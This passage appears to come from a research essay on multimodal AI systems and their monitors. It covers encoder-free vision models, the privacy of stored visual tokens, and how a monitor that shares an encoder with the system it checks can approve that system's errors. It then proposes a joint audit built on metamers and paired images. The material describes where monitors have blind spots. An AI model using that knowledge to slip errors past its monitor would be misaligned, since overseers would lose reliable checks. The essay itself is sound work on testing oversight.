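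The spacing of the tokens mattered more than how many numbers each contained. In a smaller test, the researchers recovered 21 of 24 codes from Gemma 4's full grid of 12 by 22 tokens. They recovered none after merging neighbouring tokens into a grid of 6 by 11, but still recovered 16 when they kept the full grid and cut each token from 3,840 numbers to 1,152. A developer who merges tokens to save computing power may therefore remove the detail that made the encoder-free design attractive.

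However, this privacy study tests whether someone who obtains the tokens can read private text, not whether a monitor can catch errors. The models with encoders may also retain more information than the study suggests. Qwen3-VL can answer questions about text in images, so its tokens must carry much of that text in a form the study's decoder could not use.

Retaining more visual detail does not guarantee better answers. Yang and colleagues give two examples from a model whose encoder is paired with a decoder that can rebuild the image. The model named a book's author correctly when the text on the rebuilt cover was unreadable, but gave a wrong answer in the other example, where the title was clearly legible. A monitor that receives more detail may likewise fail to use it.

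Removing the separate encoder also moves the work of encoding into the language model. Ogata and Nakashima (2026), in *Virtual Encoders in Multimodal Transformers*, trained simple classifiers to tell which of 31 things, such as a cow or a siren, an image showed. On image tokens from Gemma 4 12B, which has no separate encoder, the classifiers were 8.4% accurate at the language model's input and 95.5% at layer 21. For Qwen3-VL, which has one, accuracy was already 94.2% at the input. Gemma's early layers organised images much like the early layers of DINOv2, and its later layers more like DINOv2's later ones. The researchers call these layers a virtual encoder.

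They then added noise to Gemma's image tokens at one layer at a time and asked the model whether the pictured thing was alive. Noise at any layer up to 22 reduced accuracy to about 64.5%, the score for always giving the more common answer. Noise at layer 24 or later made almost no difference, because the model had already transferred the information it needed to other tokens.

Blind spots could form in these early layers just as they do in a separate encoder. A monitor fine-tuned from the same encoder-free model starts with the same virtual encoder as the model it monitors. Both receive the patches in nearly their original form, though, so the monitor could learn to process them differently. According to Google's *Gemma 4 12B The Developer Guide*, other Gemma 4 models use separate, frozen vision encoders. Pairing one of them with Gemma 4 12B would avoid a shared encoder, although their training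 data may still overlap.

A probe on an encoder-free model also has to read the right layer. Zhou and colleagues compared the edges in images rebuilt from Gemma 4's activity with those in the originals, and the correlation fell from 0.31 at the first layer to 0.10 at layer 12. Ogata and Nakashima found that classifiers reading layer 6 identified 87.7% of sound clips, while those reading the last layer identified only 36.1%. A probe on the last layer could therefore miss a sound that an earlier layer represented clearly.

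The extra detail also creates a privacy risk. If a monitor stores visual tokens for later review, anyone who gains access to them may be able to read documents in the images. Adding noise to the tokens did little to prevent this. Merging tokens did prevent it, but merging also removes detail that the monitor might need.

### Testing the system and its monitor together

Developers who apply these remedies still need to find out which blind spots remain, and testing the system and the monitor separately is not enough. Suppose a system misreads 100 of 1,000 images in a task with two possible answers. Two candidate monitors also misread 100 images each, and each rejects any answer that differs from its own reading. The first misreads 80 of the same images as the system and so accepts 80 wrong answers, while the second misreads 10 of them and accepts 10.

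| | System errors caught | System errors missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| First monitor | 20 | 80 | 20 |
| Second monitor | 90 | 10 | 90 |

The monitors each have an error rate of 10% when tested alone, so they look equally good. Only a joint test with the system shows that the first one misses most of the system's errors.

The audit proposed here would use three kinds of image pair, where the two images in each pair need different verdicts. Researchers have tried each kind separately, but none of the studies discussed here used all three to test a system and its monitor together.

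| Type of pair | How to make it | What researchers have tried |
|---|---|---|
| Metamers | Adjust an image that needs one verdict until its encoding matches that of an image that needs the other | Feather and colleagues tested metamers on people and other networks |
| Natural confusable pairs | Search photographs from the system's intended use for pairs that its encoder confuses | *Eyes Wide Shut?* tested such pairs on people and vision-language models |
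| Edited pairs | Change only the detail that decides the verdict | *SafetyPairs* tested guards, and Khan and colleagues tested AI judges |

The audit would have six steps.

1. **List the differences that matter.** For a system that inspects pipes, these might include a crack and a scratch, or an open valve and a closed one.
2. **Collect the pairs.** For the natural pairs, use more than one reference encoder, and have people check some candidates that no reference encoder has filtered. Include ordinary images and harmless edits, such as recompression, as controls.
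3. **Have people label the images.** At least two people should view each pair at full size, describe the difference and give the right verdict for each image, without seeing any AI output.
4. **Run the system and the monitor.** Give them one image at a time, resized exactly as in real use, and let the monitor judge the system's actual answers.
5. **Count joint failures.** Record how many of the system's wrong answers the monitor approves and how many of its right answers the monitor rejects. Repeat the test with a second monitor that has a different encoder.
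6. **Keep viewing originals after deployment.** Have people check a sample of full-size images, including some on which the system and the monitor agree.

Interpreting the metamers requires the human labels from step 3. If an adjusted picture of an intact pipe matches the encoding of a cracked one but looks unchanged to people, the encoder is over-sensitive to the adjustment. The developer should count such cases separately, because they need a different remedy.

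Step 5 also needs a comparison to be informative. If the monitor with the shared encoder approves 60% of the system's errors and the other monitor approves 25%, the encoder may be responsible. To check whether the monitors simply differ in ability, the developer can test both on wrong answers from another system with a different encoder. If the first monitor does badly only on errors from the system that shares its encoder, the encoder is more likely to be the cause. Probes on the patch tokens can then help show whether the missing detail is in the encoder's output.

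Labelling 1,000 images would take only about 17 hours of work if three people each spent 20 seconds per image. Synthesising metamers takes far more computation than running the models. Metamers and natural pairs also require access to the encoder, but edited pairs don't, so outside auditors could use them to test closed models.

The audit deliberately selects difficult images, so its failure rates would not apply to ordinary use. The developer should keep some pairs out of any further training. Otherwise the models may learn those examples and do well on a repeat of the audit while still having the underlying blind spot.

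The sample of originals in step 6 is meant to find differences that nobody thought to list. A purely random sample may need to be very large to find rare failures, so some of the originals should be images whose encodings are close to those of pairs that failed the audit. Reviewers should record their verdicts before they see the system's answer or the monitor's, because even experienced radiologists found fewer cancers when an AI had failed to mark them.
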